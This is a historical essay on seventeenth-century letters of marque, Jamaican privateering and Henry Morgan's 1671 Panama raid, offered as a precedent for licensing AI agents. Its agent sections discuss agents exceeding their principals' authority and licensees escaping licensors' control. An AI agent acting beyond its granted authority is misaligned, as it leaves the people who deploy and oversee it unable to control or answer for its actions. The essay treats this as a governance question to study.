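# Letters of marque as a precedent for licensing AI agents, and why licensors lost control in the Caribbean

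## How letters of marque worked and what an AI agent is

A letter of marque was a state's licence to a private person to seize the ships and goods of a named enemy, in return for a share of the proceeds. English kings issued such licences from the thirteenth century, and the leading European powers gave the practice up by treaty in 1856. The licences gave rulers who were short of warships a fleet that other people paid for, and gave legal protection to captains who would otherwise have been hanged for the same acts.

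Software companies now sell AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and letters of marque are being discussed again as a possible model for governing them. Can a state or an AI developer authorise a system to act on its behalf, as kings once authorised private captains? The seventeenth-century Caribbean is a good test of the idea because English and French governors there issued licences freely and then could not, or would not, restrain the men who held them. Much depends on what accompanied the licence: money at risk, written orders, and a court that decided whether the captain could keep what he had taken.

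### The licence in peace, in war and in the colonies

The earliest letters of marque were peacetime licences for recovering private losses. A merchant who had been robbed by foreigners and had failed to get redress in their courts could ask his own king for permission to take the value of his loss from any of the robber's countrymen. Morley (2000), in *British-Colonial Privateering in the War of the Spanish Succession*, gives an example from 1293. While England and Portugal were at peace, a Portuguese cruiser stopped a ship from Gascony, then an English province, and took its cargo of fruit. When the king of Portugal neither returned the fruit nor paid for it, the shipowner received a licence to seize Portuguese property for five years, or until he had made good his loss. The holder of such a licence had to account to his sovereign for anything he took beyond that sum, so the size of his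 loss limited how much he could seize.

A wartime commission, by which a king or governor authorised a captain to attack an enemy, had no such ceiling, and its holder needed no loss of his own to recover. Under Elizabeth I, the distinction between commissions and letters of reprisal blurred. Many captains sought letters of reprisal once hostilities with Spain began in 1585, and Coakley (2014), in *Agents of Colony and Crown*, describes reprisal by then as a legal fiction. A captain who attacked only Spanish ships had little to fear from a charge of piracy, even without a letter. By the eighteenth century, Morley notes, the difference between a letter of marque and a privateering commission was purely technical.

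In the Caribbean, a letter of marque usually came from a governor. Formally, according to Jameson's *Privateering and Piracy in the Colonial Period* (1923), the king commissioned the Lord High Admiral, who headed the navy and the maritime courts; the Admiral empowered colonial governors; and the governors commissioned captains. In the 1660s the Admiral was the king's brother James, Duke of York. His titles in the Colonial Society of Massachusetts' *26 January, 1666–7* extend to Jamaica, Barbados and several smaller islands.

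Governors who issued commissions were in effect licensees themselves, since their own authority came from the Crown. But Coakley argues that from the 1660s until the 1690s Jamaica's leaders, merchants and sailors authorised, funded and carried out most of the island's raids with no imperial control and little consent from the Crown. They wanted goods, labour, coin and a defence for the colony, and put these ahead of the king's interests.

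### Privateers, pirates and buccaneers

A privateer was a private warship sailing under a commission, or a man serving on one. A pirate was a sea robber who had no valid commission or acted outside the one he held. Both did much the same things to the same kinds of ship, so the commission made most of the difference between a lawful trade and a capital crime. Jameson, who gives these legal definitions, adds that it was very difficult to keep a privateer within them once he was out of sight, "especially if a merely privateering cruise was proving unprofitable".

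The Italian jurist Alberico Gentili held that a valid commission had to come from an established sovereign. As Coakley reports, the legal historian Alfred Rubin points out that this leaves whichever state catches the raider to decide whether the commission is valid. English lawyers faced this problem in 1692, when the government tried Irish seamen who held commissions from the deposed James II. William Oldys, one of the government's legal advisers, argued that men with such papers did not have the character of pirates. Matthew Tindal replied that an authority England did not recognise could not license anyone. Tindal's view prevailed, and Oldys lost his post.

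Coakley avoids calling Jamaica's raiders either pirates or privateers. "Privateer" entered English only in the 1620s, and neither word had a settled legal meaning before the 1690s. Until then, officials in Jamaica sometimes used both words for the same men doing the same things, which is a reason to be careful about reading modern legal definitions into a letter from 1665. There was still a distinction, because commissions named an enemy and a captain could get into trouble for robbing anyone else.

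"Buccaneer" is a looser word that covers any raider of the seventeenth-century Caribbean, with or without a commission. Haring's *The Buccaneers in the West Indies in the XVII Century* (1910) traces it to the hunters of wild cattle on Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share. They dried their meat on a frame that the Indians called a *boucan*. As the herds shrank, many of the hunters took to robbing Spanish ships, and in English the word came to mean the raiders. The French kept *boucanier* for the hunter and called the raider a *flibustier*, which is how their sailors pronounced "freebooter".

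### From the application to the prize court

The best record of English procedure comes from the war of 1702–1713, after the rules had tightened. Jamaica used a rougher version of the same procedure in the 1660s.

An applicant for a licence of reprisal had to prove his grievance and state its value in money. State papers of the 1620s on British History Online show an official hearing complaints against Spanish subjects in the Low Countries and sending the Duke of Buckingham, then Admiral, the names of those who had proved their case. An applicant for a wartime commission had less to prove. He had to describe his ship and arrange security, and in the West Indies, according to Morley, he might also have to bribe the governor.

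A commission could confine a captain to a stretch of sea, and governors sometimes granted one for only a few months, which let them review the captain before renewing it. Commissions also came with instructions. The Admiralty's later code, which Morley describes, required a captain to help friendly ships in distress, keep a journal, and report what he learned of the enemy's movements. He had to bring his prisoners into port, and abandoning them on a remote coast was a crime. He also had to deliver a prize (a captured ship or cargo) without opening or selling the goods in the hold, although he and his men could pillage most of what lay on or above the gun deck.

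The licensor took a bond to hold the captain to these terms, a sum that the captain or his backers would forfeit if he broke them. A rule of 1674 set the bond at £1,500 for a ship with fewer than 150 men and £3,000 for a larger crew. Jamaica's governor had asked for less in July 1670, when his instructions for Henry Morgan's fleet required £1,000 from each captain who still lacked a commission, according to the summary in the Calendar of State Papers Colonial's *America and West Indies*.

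The bond was especially important because the state paid for neither ship nor crew and so had no other financial hold on the voyage. *Let Privateers Marque Terrorism* (DeWitte, 2007), which argues for reviving letters of marque for use against terrorist groups, treats this private funding as the key to the institution. The crew signed articles of agreement, which fixed their shares and, in the later wars, bound them not to plunder a prize before the court had ruled on it. They usually sailed on the terms "no purchase, no pay", where "purchase" was the old word for plunder, so they earned nothing unless they captured something.

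A captor did not own a captured ship or goods until a prize court condemned them, meaning it ruled that they were the enemy's and had been lawfully seized. The captor filed a claim and produced the ship's papers and two or three of the captured crew. The court asked these crew members up to 34 questions about the vessel's nationality, destination and owners. Neutral merchants who thought the goods were theirs could file a counter-claim. If the captor's captain had broken his instructions, he could lose his commission, his bond or the prize, and he could be executed for murder or robbery.

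Under English law, only the High Court of Admiralty in London could decide whether a privateer's capture was lawful. Jamaica's governors set up their own courts in the 1660s anyway, and Morley calls those early colonial trials "wholly illegal". The Crown did not accept the practice until 1689, so for about 25 years the same local government could both license a captain and rule on his captures.

### Dividing a prize

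Once the court had condemned a prize, England's Admiral took a tenth of the proceeds and the king took a fifteenth, shares known as the "tenths and fifteenths". Suppose a prize fetches £1,000 after costs. The Admiral's tenth is £100. The king's fifteenth is about £67 if his officers calculate it on the whole £1,000, or £60 if they calculate it on the £900 left after the Admiral's share. The captors keep about £833 or £840, so the choice of base hardly matters to them.

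Owners and crew then divided the remainder by private agreement. In the war of 1702–1713 they generally took half each, which would give each side a little under £420 from this prize. The Crown had by then waived its share, and later legislation also dropped the Admiral's tenth.

Buccaneers shared their plunder differently. Haring quotes the account of Exquemelin, a surgeon who sailed with them between 1668 and 1674. Before dividing the plunder, the crew used the common stock to pay the captain for the use of his ship, the carpenter 100 or 150 pieces of eight (Spanish silver coins) and the surgeon 200 or 250. They also paid compensation for wounds: 600 pieces of eight or six slaves for a right arm, and 100 pieces of eight or one slave for an eye. The men split the rest equally, except that the captain drew five or six portions and a boy half of one. Haring adds that when such crews sailed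 under commissions from Jamaica or French Tortuga, they set aside a tenth of the profits for the governor.

French practice differed mainly in leaving more to custom. The French Admiralty took a tenth too, according to an online encyclopaedia article, *Purse money*, but the government sometimes waived it when it wanted more raiding. No ordinance fixed how owners and crews divided the proceeds. A prize council judged the captures, but so slowly that ships and cargoes deteriorated.

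### The Harmanson case

Richard Browne, a ship's surgeon, served under a captain who ignored his terms. The Calendar of State Papers Colonial summarises Browne's letter about it, written from Port Royal, Jamaica's chief harbour, on 8 August 1670. About October 1669, off Cuba, the captain, John Harmanson, chased a vessel that turned out to be a Dutch ship from Amsterdam under a Captain Van Ducker. England was at peace with the Dutch, and Van Ducker produced a pass from Sir Thomas Modyford, the governor of Jamaica. Browne says he argued for letting the ship go, but Harmanson took seventeen cases of goods and three small casks of brandy. He drew a bill on his ship's owners for them, apparently to make the robbery look like a purchase.

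Another letter, which Browne had written the day before, suggests a motive. His ship held a commission against the Spaniards, but they were sailing in fleets, and in a long cruise it had taken almost nothing except provisions. Browne complained that after eighteen months at sea he had not made twopence. "No purchase, no pay" spared the king the crew's wages, but it also gave hungry men a strong reason to rob the next ship they met, whatever its flag.

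Van Ducker reached Jamaica, cleared himself there and sued Harmanson's security. By August 1670 Harmanson was in prison "for his misdemeanors". Browne did not know how the suit had ended, so it is unclear whether anybody paid. But the bond had given a foreign victim someone to sue in the licensor's own port, which was much of its purpose.

For that to happen, the victim had to survive and get to Jamaica, and the captain had to come back within the governor's reach. It may have helped that Harmanson had flouted the governor's own pass, which gave Modyford a reason to care.

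### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser and a payment account, to pursue a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, distinguish agents from language models by whether they take action. A language model can write an itinerary for a person to book, whereas an agent books the flights itself and uses the result to choose its next step. It repeats this process in pursuit of a goal set by its developer, its user or both.

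An agent is semi-autonomous when a person sets the goal and limits and can step in, but the software chooses the steps. When a user asks a shopping agent for groceries, for example, it picks the shop, compares prices and pays. Riedl and Desai cite a real case in which a shopping agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Users don't spell out every limit, so the agent has to fill the gaps. A privateer captain had to do the same, because he spent months at sea with only a page or two of instructions.

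In law, the word "agent" has an older meaning, which is a person who agrees to act for another, the principal, under the principal's control. The law expects agents to use some discretion but holds them liable if they exceed their authority. If a principal allows $100 for a delivery and the agent spends $150 without authority, the agent owes the extra $50. Riedl and Desai stress that this discipline does not carry over to software agents, which cannot face the financial and even criminal penalties that human agents can. The captain, Harmanson, could go to prison, and his backers could lose their money. For an AI agent, some person or company has to bear those risks.

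Who that would be depends on who grants the authority and who receives it. In one scheme, a state licenses a company that runs AI agents. In the other, a developer (the company that builds the AI model) authorises the agent itself, and a deployer (the company or person that sets it to work) sends it out.

| Role in the Caribbean | A state licenses a company that runs agents | A developer authorises the agent itself |
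|---|---|---|
| King, the source of authority | The state | The developer |
| Governor, who grants it locally | A regulator or ministry | The deployer |
| Shipowner, who pays for the voyage and backs the bond | The company's investors or insurers | The deployer |
| Captain, who holds the commission | The company and its managers | The AI agent |
| Crew, who do the work | The AI agents | Other agents that it directs |

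The company scheme is much closer to a letter of marque. A sovereign grants the licence, and the holder can sign a bond, own property and appear in court. The agents are like the crew, and the company must control them by whatever means it has, much as a captain relied on the ship's articles and his own authority.

The developer scheme resembles the old licence but lacks its legal force. A king's commission turned robbery into lawful capture. A developer cannot do this because, as Riedl and Desai put it, "the principal's authority never supersedes the law". Its permission is more like a shipowner's orders to his captain. The deployer both approves the agent's work and profits from it, much like the governors of Jamaica and Tortuga, who took a tenth from the captains they licensed.

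## Henry Morgan's commission and the Panama raid of 1671

In July 1670 Sir Thomas Modyford, the governor of Jamaica, commissioned Henry Morgan to attack the Spanish, who had raided the island's coast. Six months later Morgan took Panama, the port through which Spain shipped the silver of Peru, even though England and Spain had already signed a peace treaty. The King had both men arrested and later knighted Morgan. Their orders and many of their letters survive, so historians can compare what the licence permitted with what Morgan did.

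### A governor sent to stop the raids

England had taken Jamaica from Spain in 1655, and Spain had never accepted the loss. The island lay among Spanish colonies and seldom had a royal warship to protect it. Privateers supplied ships and men for its defence, and they captured Spanish letters that gave the governor some warning of an attack.

Charles II wanted better relations with Spain, and when Modyford took office in June 1664 he tried to end the raids. On 11 June he and his council forbade anyone to seize Spanish ships or goods under an existing commission. Two weeks later, no more than three privateers had handed in their commissions, according to letters in the Calendar of State Papers Colonial. Colonel Edward Morgan, a councillor and Henry Morgan's uncle, reported that 14 or 15 ships were still at sea with 2,000 or 3,000 men. He feared they would come back only to lead an enemy against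 Jamaica, whose fortifications could not lodge 100 soldiers.

Modyford used force against the privateers for a few months. In August, according to the copy of Haring's history on the website The Pirate King, Jamaica returned two captured vessels to their Spanish owners and kept the rudder and sails of the captor, Captain Searles, as security. The following February a court condemned about fourteen men to death for piracy. Then Modyford received a letter from London telling him to treat the privateers gently, because ministers were preparing for war with the Dutch and wanted their help. He pardoned all the condemned men except three, whom he reprieved, and offered commissions against the Dutch. Captains took out two before nightfall. In his report, in the Calendar of State Papers Colonial, Modyford also wrote that the French governor of Tortuga had been licensing English privateers.

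The new commissions named the Dutch as the enemy, but many captains preferred Spanish targets. Around the end of 1665, two or three hundred privateers marched 42 miles into Cuba and burned the town of Santo Spirito, whose people had refused to sell them food. According to Earle's *Sack of Panamá* (Macmillan), the captains justified this with Portuguese commissions from Tortuga's French governor, since Portugal was in revolt against Spain. Modyford was impressed, and wrote on 1 March 1666, in a letter in the Calendar of State Papers Colonial, that such actions found the Spaniards "in all places very weak and very wealthy". A fleet meant for the Dutch island of Curaçao also broke up. Modyford admitted in June, in a letter on British History Online, that its captains had obeyed nobody and gone off on plans of their own.

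By then he was licensing attacks on Spain again. The Duke of Albemarle, who commanded the King's army, had left the choice to him, according to another letter on British History Online. The Calendar of State Papers Colonial lists twelve reasons the council gave him on 22 February 1666 for licensing the attacks. Privateers brought in cheap goods and coin, bought the planters' food, and paid the King and the Duke of York their shares of each prize. The councillors also thought that only commissions would stop the buccaneers of Hispaniola, Tortuga and Cuba from turning on Jamaica.

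In a letter of August 1666 in the Calendar of State Papers Colonial, Modyford wrote that he had changed his policy because Port Royal was emptying. Its guard had fallen from 600 men to 138, and it recovered to nearly 400 after he announced the new commissions. He gave these figures to defend a policy that also made him money. Cruikshank reports in *The Life of Sir Henry Morgan* (1935) that Modyford charged £20 for a commission and put his total receipts at about £400. But Modyford also said he had spent £2,500 of his own money on Port Royal's defences, so the fees alone probably do not explain why he changed his mind.

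### The terms of July 1670

Modyford called in the commissions again in May 1669. About a year later the governor of Curaçao sent him a copy of an order dated 20 April 1669, in which Spain's Queen Regent told her governors in the Indies to make war on the English. Spanish raiders had meanwhile landed in Jamaica, burned houses and carried off prisoners. On 29 June 1670 the council advised Modyford to commission Morgan. It relied on a clause in the King's instructions that let the governor act in an emergency and report afterwards.

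The Calendar of State Papers Colonial dates the commission and its instructions 2 July; Cruikshank, who prints both in full, has 22 July. Modyford gave Morgan command of all the ships fitted out for Jamaica's defence and told him to destroy enemy vessels. Morgan could also land at Santiago de Cuba, where Modyford believed the Spaniards were gathering an invasion force. The commission also let him land at any other enemy place where he "shall be informed" that the enemy had stores for the war or a meeting point for troops. He had to follow any orders he received from the King, the Duke of York or the governor.

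Modyford instructed Morgan to offer the Spaniards in Santiago their estates and the slaves their freedom if he could hold the town. If he could not, he was to burn it, kill most of the enslaved men and send the women to Jamaica for sale, with the proceeds going to the fleet. In the next article, Modyford told him to match the Spaniards' treatment of prisoners or, better, to exceed it in "Civility and Humanity".

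The men sailed on "the old pleasing Account of no purchase no pay" and would divide everything they took by their usual rules. Morgan could grant commissions to captains who had none, provided each gave security of £1,000. Nobody could sell a captured ship before it reached the port that had issued the captor's commission, which gave the licensor a chance to inspect it. But the instructions mention no bond from Morgan himself, and Modyford set no expiry date for the commission. He left anything he had not foreseen to Morgan's "well known prudence and conduct".

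On 1 August Modyford tried to tighten his hold on the other captains, who had an "old lawless custom" of leaving a fleet when they pleased. Morgan was to court-martial any captain who planned to leave and give his commission to someone more reliable. If he caught one who had already left, he was to send him to Jamaica as a prisoner. Morgan also had to report his movements so that Modyford could send further orders. These instructions made Morgan responsible for enforcing the licence at sea, but nobody in the fleet had that power over him.

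Modyford defended the scheme on 6 July in a letter to Lord Ashley, one of the King's ministers. He conceded that a petty governor with no money might seem rash to make war on so rich a prince. But he said he was employing about 1,500 men who would never become planters, with "the ships, arms, ammunition their own, their victuals and pay the enemy's". Orders from London would have taken at least six months, he wrote, and by then the Spaniards would have assembled their forces. The delay was a good reason to let a governor act without waiting for orders, but it also meant that an order to stop the war might reach him too late.

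### The recall that failed

An order to restrain the privateers was already on its way when Modyford signed the commission. Lord Arlington, the Secretary of State, had written it at Whitehall on 12 June, while an English ambassador was negotiating in Madrid. According to the summary in the Calendar of State Papers Colonial, Modyford was to keep the privateers in whatever state the letter found them until Spain gave a final answer, provided they committed no hostilities on land. The order did not cancel their commissions, so Morgan could still take Spanish ships, but he could no longer attack Santiago or Panama.

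England and Spain signed the Treaty of Madrid on 8 July by the English calendar (18 July by the Spanish). That was six days after Morgan's commission, or two weeks before it if Cruikshank's date is right. Both kings promised to call in all commissions and letters of marque. But the news had to cross the Atlantic, and the English government later allowed eight months from 10 October 1670 for publishing the treaty in Jamaica.

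The main source for what happened to Arlington's order is a letter Modyford wrote on 20 August, now in the Calendar of State Papers Colonial. By his account, the order reached him on 13 August, a day after Morgan had sailed from Port Royal. He called Morgan back, told him what the King wanted, and charged him to obey and to carry on the war with all possible moderation. Morgan answered that he would observe the order as far as he could, with two exceptions. He would have to land for wood, water and food or else abandon the expedition, and he would attack a town if he was sure the Spaniards were gathering troops or stores there against Jamaica. The second exception restored nearly everything the King had just taken away. Modyford reported no objection, and Morgan sailed again on 14 August.

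Modyford may have received Arlington's letter earlier than he said. On 11 August, the day before the fleet first left, the surgeon Richard Browne wrote that a Mr Stubbs had arrived from England with a large packet from the King for the governor. Browne did not know what was in it. If it held Arlington's letter, Modyford already had the order when he let Morgan go. This can't be proved, but it matters less because Morgan came back and the governor let him leave a second time.

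In the same letter of 20 August, Modyford argued against suppressing the privateers by force. He proposed to refuse them commissions once there was peace and let them drift into other work. He warned that harsher methods would drive them into foreign service or lead them to "set up for themselves". He had some evidence for this, since English captains had gone to Tortuga for commissions when Jamaica refused them. The argument also suited Modyford, who had just sent out the largest privateering fleet in the Caribbean.

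Modyford had another chance to recall Morgan that winter, when private letters told him of the treaty. He sent Morgan a copy of the articles, explained that he had no orders to recall him, and advised him to do nothing that might spoil the peace. The ship missed Morgan at his old anchorage off Hispaniola. Modyford sent it out again, but Cruikshank does not say whether it found him. Cruikshank does record that a reply from Modyford reached Morgan on the coast of Panama in January, after Morgan had reported his plan and before he marched inland. The letters are lost, but Morgan later maintained that Modyford "gave no countermand at all".

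### The raid and its proceeds

By December Morgan had 36 ships and about 1,800 men, some of them French. Santiago, the only target the commission named, now looked too difficult to attack because its single landing place was fortified and the fleet would face winter storms. On 2 December the captains met to choose another target. Two Spanish prisoners had sworn that men at Cartagena were arming against the English and that the president of Panama had issued commissions against them. A committee of sixteen officers chose Panama and gave those commissions as its reason. Cruikshank suspects that the prospect of plunder considerably influenced the debate, although the officers left it out of their report.

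An advance party stormed the castle at the mouth of the Chagres river in late December. On 8 January 1671 Morgan started upriver with about 1,400 men, who ran out of food on the way and ate leather. They routed the Spanish defenders outside Panama on 18 January. Most of the city burned, and Morgan and the Spanish president both reported that the Spaniards had set the fire. Morgan's men stayed until 14 February, searching the country and the islands in the bay for people and goods, and by his count they took nearly 3,000 prisoners. The richest inhabitants had already shipped much of their treasure away.

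Morgan valued the plunder and ransoms at £30,000, while Browne and others estimated as much as £70,000. After the tenth and the fifteenth were deducted, the lower figure would leave £25,000, or about £14 for each of 1,800 men, before the officers, shipowners and wounded took their extra shares. The higher figure would give about £32 each. Cruikshank reports that an ordinary seaman received £10, and an English newsletter of July 1671 reported £16. Those payments fit Morgan's total better, but they could also be low because he cheated his men in the division, as they accused him of doing.

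### Which acts broke the licence

The commission plainly allowed Morgan to land, fight and plunder, and it did not confine him to Santiago. The Panama raid is harder to justify under it, because Morgan needed information that the Spaniards were collecting stores or troops at the place he attacked. Prisoners had sworn that there were recruits at Cartagena, but they said of Panama only that its president had granted commissions and encouraged attacks on Jamaica. Morgan did tell Modyford on 3 December that soldiers were also enlisting around Panama. Since this condition depended on what Morgan had heard, and he and his officers were left to judge it, Modyford would have had trouble proving a breach even if he had wanted to.

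Arlington's order supports a much stronger case against Morgan as a pirate than the treaty does. His commission bound him to follow the King's orders, and he had known since August that the King forbade attacks on land. On a strict reading, he broke his licence when his men attacked the castle at Chagres. His best defence was that the governor had heard his exceptions and let him sail. The treaty bound the two kings to recall their commissions, but nobody had yet recalled Morgan's.

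Three of his captains broke their terms more plainly. In the autumn of 1670, while Morgan was still collecting ships, they sacked Granada in Nicaragua without permission. Modyford reproved them, but he thought it unwise "to press the matter too far at this juncture" and sent them to join the fleet. One of the three, Lawrence Prince, helped lead the vanguard at Panama.

Browne accused Edward Collier, Morgan's second-in-command, of killing a friar after granting him quarter, which would have violated the instruction on prisoners. The surgeon Exquemelin also described torture. Morgan denied it, but Cruikshank thinks some of his men probably did use torture.

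After the plunder was divided at Chagres, only four or five ships sailed for Jamaica with Morgan. All of the French and many of the English said they were going raiding on their own account. Modyford had tried in August to prevent English captains from deserting in this way, but Morgan no longer had the force to arrest anyone. Many of the men complained that Morgan had deserted them.

### The arrests and the knighthood

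On 31 May 1671 Jamaica's council thanked Morgan for carrying out his commission. The government in London had already decided to replace Modyford, before it knew that Panama had fallen. His successor, Sir Thomas Lynch, landed on 25 June, according to a note on British History Online, with secret orders to arrest Modyford for attacking the Spaniards against the King's express commands. The government had already put Modyford's son Charles in the Tower of London as a hostage.

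Lynch waited until August, then invited Modyford and several councillors aboard a royal frigate. He had told only one man of his plan, that same morning, according to the Calendar of State Papers Colonial. He showed Modyford the King's orders but promised him that his life and fortune were safe. He explained that the King had to show displeasure at "such an unseasonable irruption".

Modyford had prepared a defence in fifteen points. He cited Arlington's letter as an order to keep the privateers as they were when it arrived, and left out its condition about attacks on land. He also argued that a recall would have been useless, because men who had paid for their own ships, arms and food would not have obeyed it. He may have been right, but he had never tried a full recall. His own letters also weaken the argument, because Morgan had returned when he sent for him in August, and Modyford had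 boasted that month that the crews were under stricter discipline than ever before.

Modyford, the governor who had commissioned Morgan, spent more than two years in the Tower of London, never stood trial, and returned to Jamaica as its chief justice. His successor, Lynch, sent Morgan to England as a prisoner in April 1672, but Cruikshank found no evidence that Morgan was ever in the Tower. England was at war with the Dutch again and Jamaica was short of defenders, and by August 1673 Morgan was advising the King on how to protect the island. In November 1674 the King made him lieutenant-governor of Jamaica, and knighted him soon afterwards.

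Morgan's ship was wrecked off Hispaniola on the voyage out. Captain Thomas Rogers, who had led Morgan's advance guard on the march to Panama, picked him up and took him to Port Royal. Rogers was still attacking Spaniards, now under a French commission.

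## How English and French governors tried to withdraw their commissions, 1671–1697

Captain Rogers was one of many English privateers who took French commissions after Jamaica stopped licensing attacks on Spain. Charles II's government had hoped to prevent this by sending Sir Thomas Lynch to Jamaica in 1671 with generous terms for any privateer who would give up privateering. Later governors added new laws and manhunts. The French had the same problem about a decade later.

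### Lynch's pardon

Lynch had instructions to revoke every commission against Spain and to pardon all the privateers' offences since June 1660. Privateers who accepted the pardon could keep the goods they had taken, except for the tenths and fifteenths, and Cruikshank notes that Lynch was not to press for those if it would put men off. Privateers who wanted to farm would get 35 acres each. Those with ships could trade on the same terms as English-built vessels, and those who wanted to keep fighting could join the navy for pay. The land was a weak inducement, since anyone who settled in Jamaica ordinarily got 30 acres, according to Lynch's report of August 1671 in the Calendar of State Papers Colonial.

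Lynch proclaimed the pardon at Port Royal on 15 August, three days after he arrested Modyford. On 20 August he told Lord Arlington that he had sent proclamations to all the privateers' haunts, promising not to arrest anyone who came in within six months. He had also asked Bermuda, New England, New York, Virginia and the English islands of the eastern Caribbean to seize any who stayed out. He had declared them pirates in the Spanish ports, and he meant to ask Tortuga to turn them away. He took the crews' side against their commanders over the Panama plunder. He wrote that all this "will infallibly bring them all in".

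Some of the best-known privateers did accept the pardon. Lawrence Prince, one of Morgan's captains at Panama, became a lieutenant in one of the King's ships. In a December letter in the Calendar of State Papers Colonial, Lynch explained that he wanted the Spaniards to see the privateers serving the King. He was also delaying Morgan's voyage to England, partly because Morgan was ill and partly because Lynch feared that the arrest would make the others doubt the pardon.

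### The captains who stayed out

In the same letter Lynch counted three privateers still at sea: a Captain Diego and two Dutchmen, Yallahs and Martin. Haring adds an Englishman named Thurston. Thurston and Diego held commissions from Modyford, ignored the pardon, and brought captured Spanish ships to Tortuga. Diego may have been Diego Grillo, a Havana-born captain whom the Spaniards caught and killed in 1673.

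Yallahs sold his frigate to the Spanish governor of Campeche, in Mexico, for 7,000 pieces of eight and agreed to hunt the English ships whose crews cut timber on that coast. Lynch had sent a royal frigate under Captain Wilgress to catch him, but accounts of what happened differ. Lynch wrote that the Spanish governor lent two boats for the arrest and that Yallahs refused to surrender to boats. According to another letter, in the Calendar of State Papers Colonial, Wilgress found Yallahs at dinner with the governor, who protected him and later gave him a commission against the English. Merchants complained that Yallahs had taken five English vessels by December 1671, and Haring puts his final total at twelve or more.

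Wilgress did nearly as much harm to the peace as the man he was chasing. Lynch dismissed him after he ran a Spanish vessel ashore, stole timber, and let his men burn Spanish huts on another island.

By January 1672 Lynch was much less confident. He wrote, in a letter in the Calendar of State Papers Colonial, that "this cursed trade" sprang up like weeds as fast as he cut it down. He could not find enough faithful men at Port Royal to crew a ship against one pirate with 90 followers. But he thought his notices to other ports had made the more reasonable privateers give up, reasoning that thieves depended on somebody to receive the goods. One captain who had recently come in had lost his crew because he refused to rob an English sloop that the men believed was carrying 15,000 pieces of eight.

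Catching offenders did not always lead to punishment. Early in 1672 Major Beeston captured an English captain and a French one who had taken part in raids on Cuba. Lynch offered the Frenchman to the Spanish governor of Santiago, who refused to punish him because he feared the man's comrades. A court at Port Royal then condemned both captains to death. Several councillors and ship captains begged for a reprieve because they saw no reason for Jamaica to execute men on Spain's behalf, and the English captain went to London as a prisoner.

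The pardon nevertheless had some effect. Lynch reported a general break-up of the privateers towards the end of 1672, according to the editor's preface to the state papers on British History Online. But he was judging his own policy, and he could not easily have told a crew that had disbanded from one that had left Jamaica for Tortuga.

### The two trials of Captain Johnson

Captain Johnson had fled Port Royal with about ten men as soon as Lynch proclaimed the peace. They seized a Spanish ship of eighteen guns and killed her captain and twelve or fourteen of the crew. Johnson then gathered at least a hundred English and French followers and robbed ships around Havana. In 1672 he grew tired of the French and sailed for Jamaica to make terms, but a hurricane blew him ashore there and Lynch arrested him.

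Lynch ordered Colonel Modyford, the former governor's son, to assemble the justices, try Johnson and execute him at once. Modyford delayed the trial and told none of the justices about these orders. By Lynch's account, which Haring quotes, Johnson and two of his men "confessed enough to hang a hundred honester persons", but Modyford told the jury they could not find against him. Johnson went free and came to drink with his judges half an hour after the court rose.

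Lynch arrested Johnson again, dismissed Modyford from the council and reversed the verdict on the ground of "material errors". He presided over the second trial himself, obtained a full confession and had him executed. Lynch complained that people in Jamaica mourned Johnson like an early Christian martyr.

In his answer, dated January 1673 in the Calendar of State Papers Colonial, King Charles approved of the sentence but condemned the way Lynch had reached it. He said that once a court had cleared Johnson, Lynch should have referred the case to London, however guilty Johnson was. To show Spain that he was sincere, Charles also ordered Lynch to remove Colonel Modyford, and everyone else who had deliberately acquitted Johnson, from all public office. In future, Lynch was to try pirates under maritime law, which did not use juries.

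This last order caused trouble for the next governor, Lord Vaughan. In April 1676 he tried a captain named John Deane in the Admiralty court for robbing an English ship of wine and a cable, and sentenced him to death. The government in London then told Vaughan that a statute of Henry VIII forbade such trials and required a common-law court with a special royal commission. Vaughan had already pardoned Deane, who had confessed and begged for mercy. He replied that the sentence had still frightened several privateers into submitting. London did not send Jamaica a standing commission for piracy trials until late 1677, so for six years after the 1671 pardon its governors had no safe way to convict the men who refused it.

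### Logwood as work for former privateers

Cutting logwood was the most promising peaceful trade for men who had neither the money nor the patience to plant sugar. The tree yields a dye and grew on the coasts of Campeche, Yucatan and Honduras, in places where few Spaniards lived. Haring gives its price as £25 or £30 a ton. Modyford had recommended the trade in 1670 to keep his "soldiery men" out of mischief but available for the next war. He listed 32 Jamaican ships in the trade, with 74 guns and 424 men, most of them former privateers. More than four times as many men had sailed with Morgan.

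Spanish law reserved logwood for Spanish subjects, and Lynch expected the cutting to wreck the peace he had come to enforce. He allowed the cutting without authorising it, and required anyone who landed logwood at Port Royal to swear that he had not stolen it or harmed any Spaniard. When the governor of Campeche complained, Lynch replied that he had given nobody permission to cut. He begged London for instructions. Sir William Godolphin, the English ambassador in Madrid, advised that Spain had the law on its side, but that the King could tolerate cutting in remote places so long as he did not authorise it. The Council for Plantations, which advised the King on the colonies, agreed in October 1672.

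With no licence to cite, Lynch could not protest when Yallahs seized the logwood cutters' ships. That November, he could only order the cutters to sail in groups of at least four. Meanwhile, Spain's Queen Regent told her governors to encourage privateers of their own against foreigners who took the wood. Logwood cutting gave some former raiders a living, but it also gave Spain a reason to license new privateers, and within a few years English captains were using it as a cover for raids.

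### English crews under French commissions

Vaughan arrived as governor in March 1675, with Morgan as his deputy. He proclaimed that he would treat men who kept raiding as pirates, and many of them went to Tortuga and took French commissions against the Spaniards. The French governor had become a rival licensor, an authority willing to license men whom another had refused.

In letters that Cruikshank summarises, Vaughan accused his own deputy, Morgan, of recommending English captains to the French governor and investing in their voyages. He also said that Morgan's brother-in-law, Robert Byndloss, had authority to collect the French tenths on prizes that these captains brought to Jamaica. If Vaughan was right, Jamaica's deputy governor was helping a foreign power replace the licences that England had withdrawn.

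Governor Vaughan laid his evidence against Morgan before the council in July 1676. It included copies of two letters from March 1675, in which Morgan told privateers, among them Captain Rogers, that the governor would welcome them at Port Royal. Morgan called the letters forgeries and insisted that he had not written to any privateer since his return. But his secretary, Charles Barré, admitted copying two such letters. Barré added in a later statement that Morgan had asked for Vaughan's approval and held the letters back when Vaughan refused. So Morgan probably wrote them, but nobody proved that he sent them.

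The charge against Byndloss looks stronger. According to Vaughan, Byndloss had defended the collection as legal and said that the Spaniards did the same at Cadiz and San Sebastian. But Vaughan was a hostile witness. Haring thinks Vaughan violently disliked Morgan from the start, and the Privy Council in London left Morgan in office for another six years.

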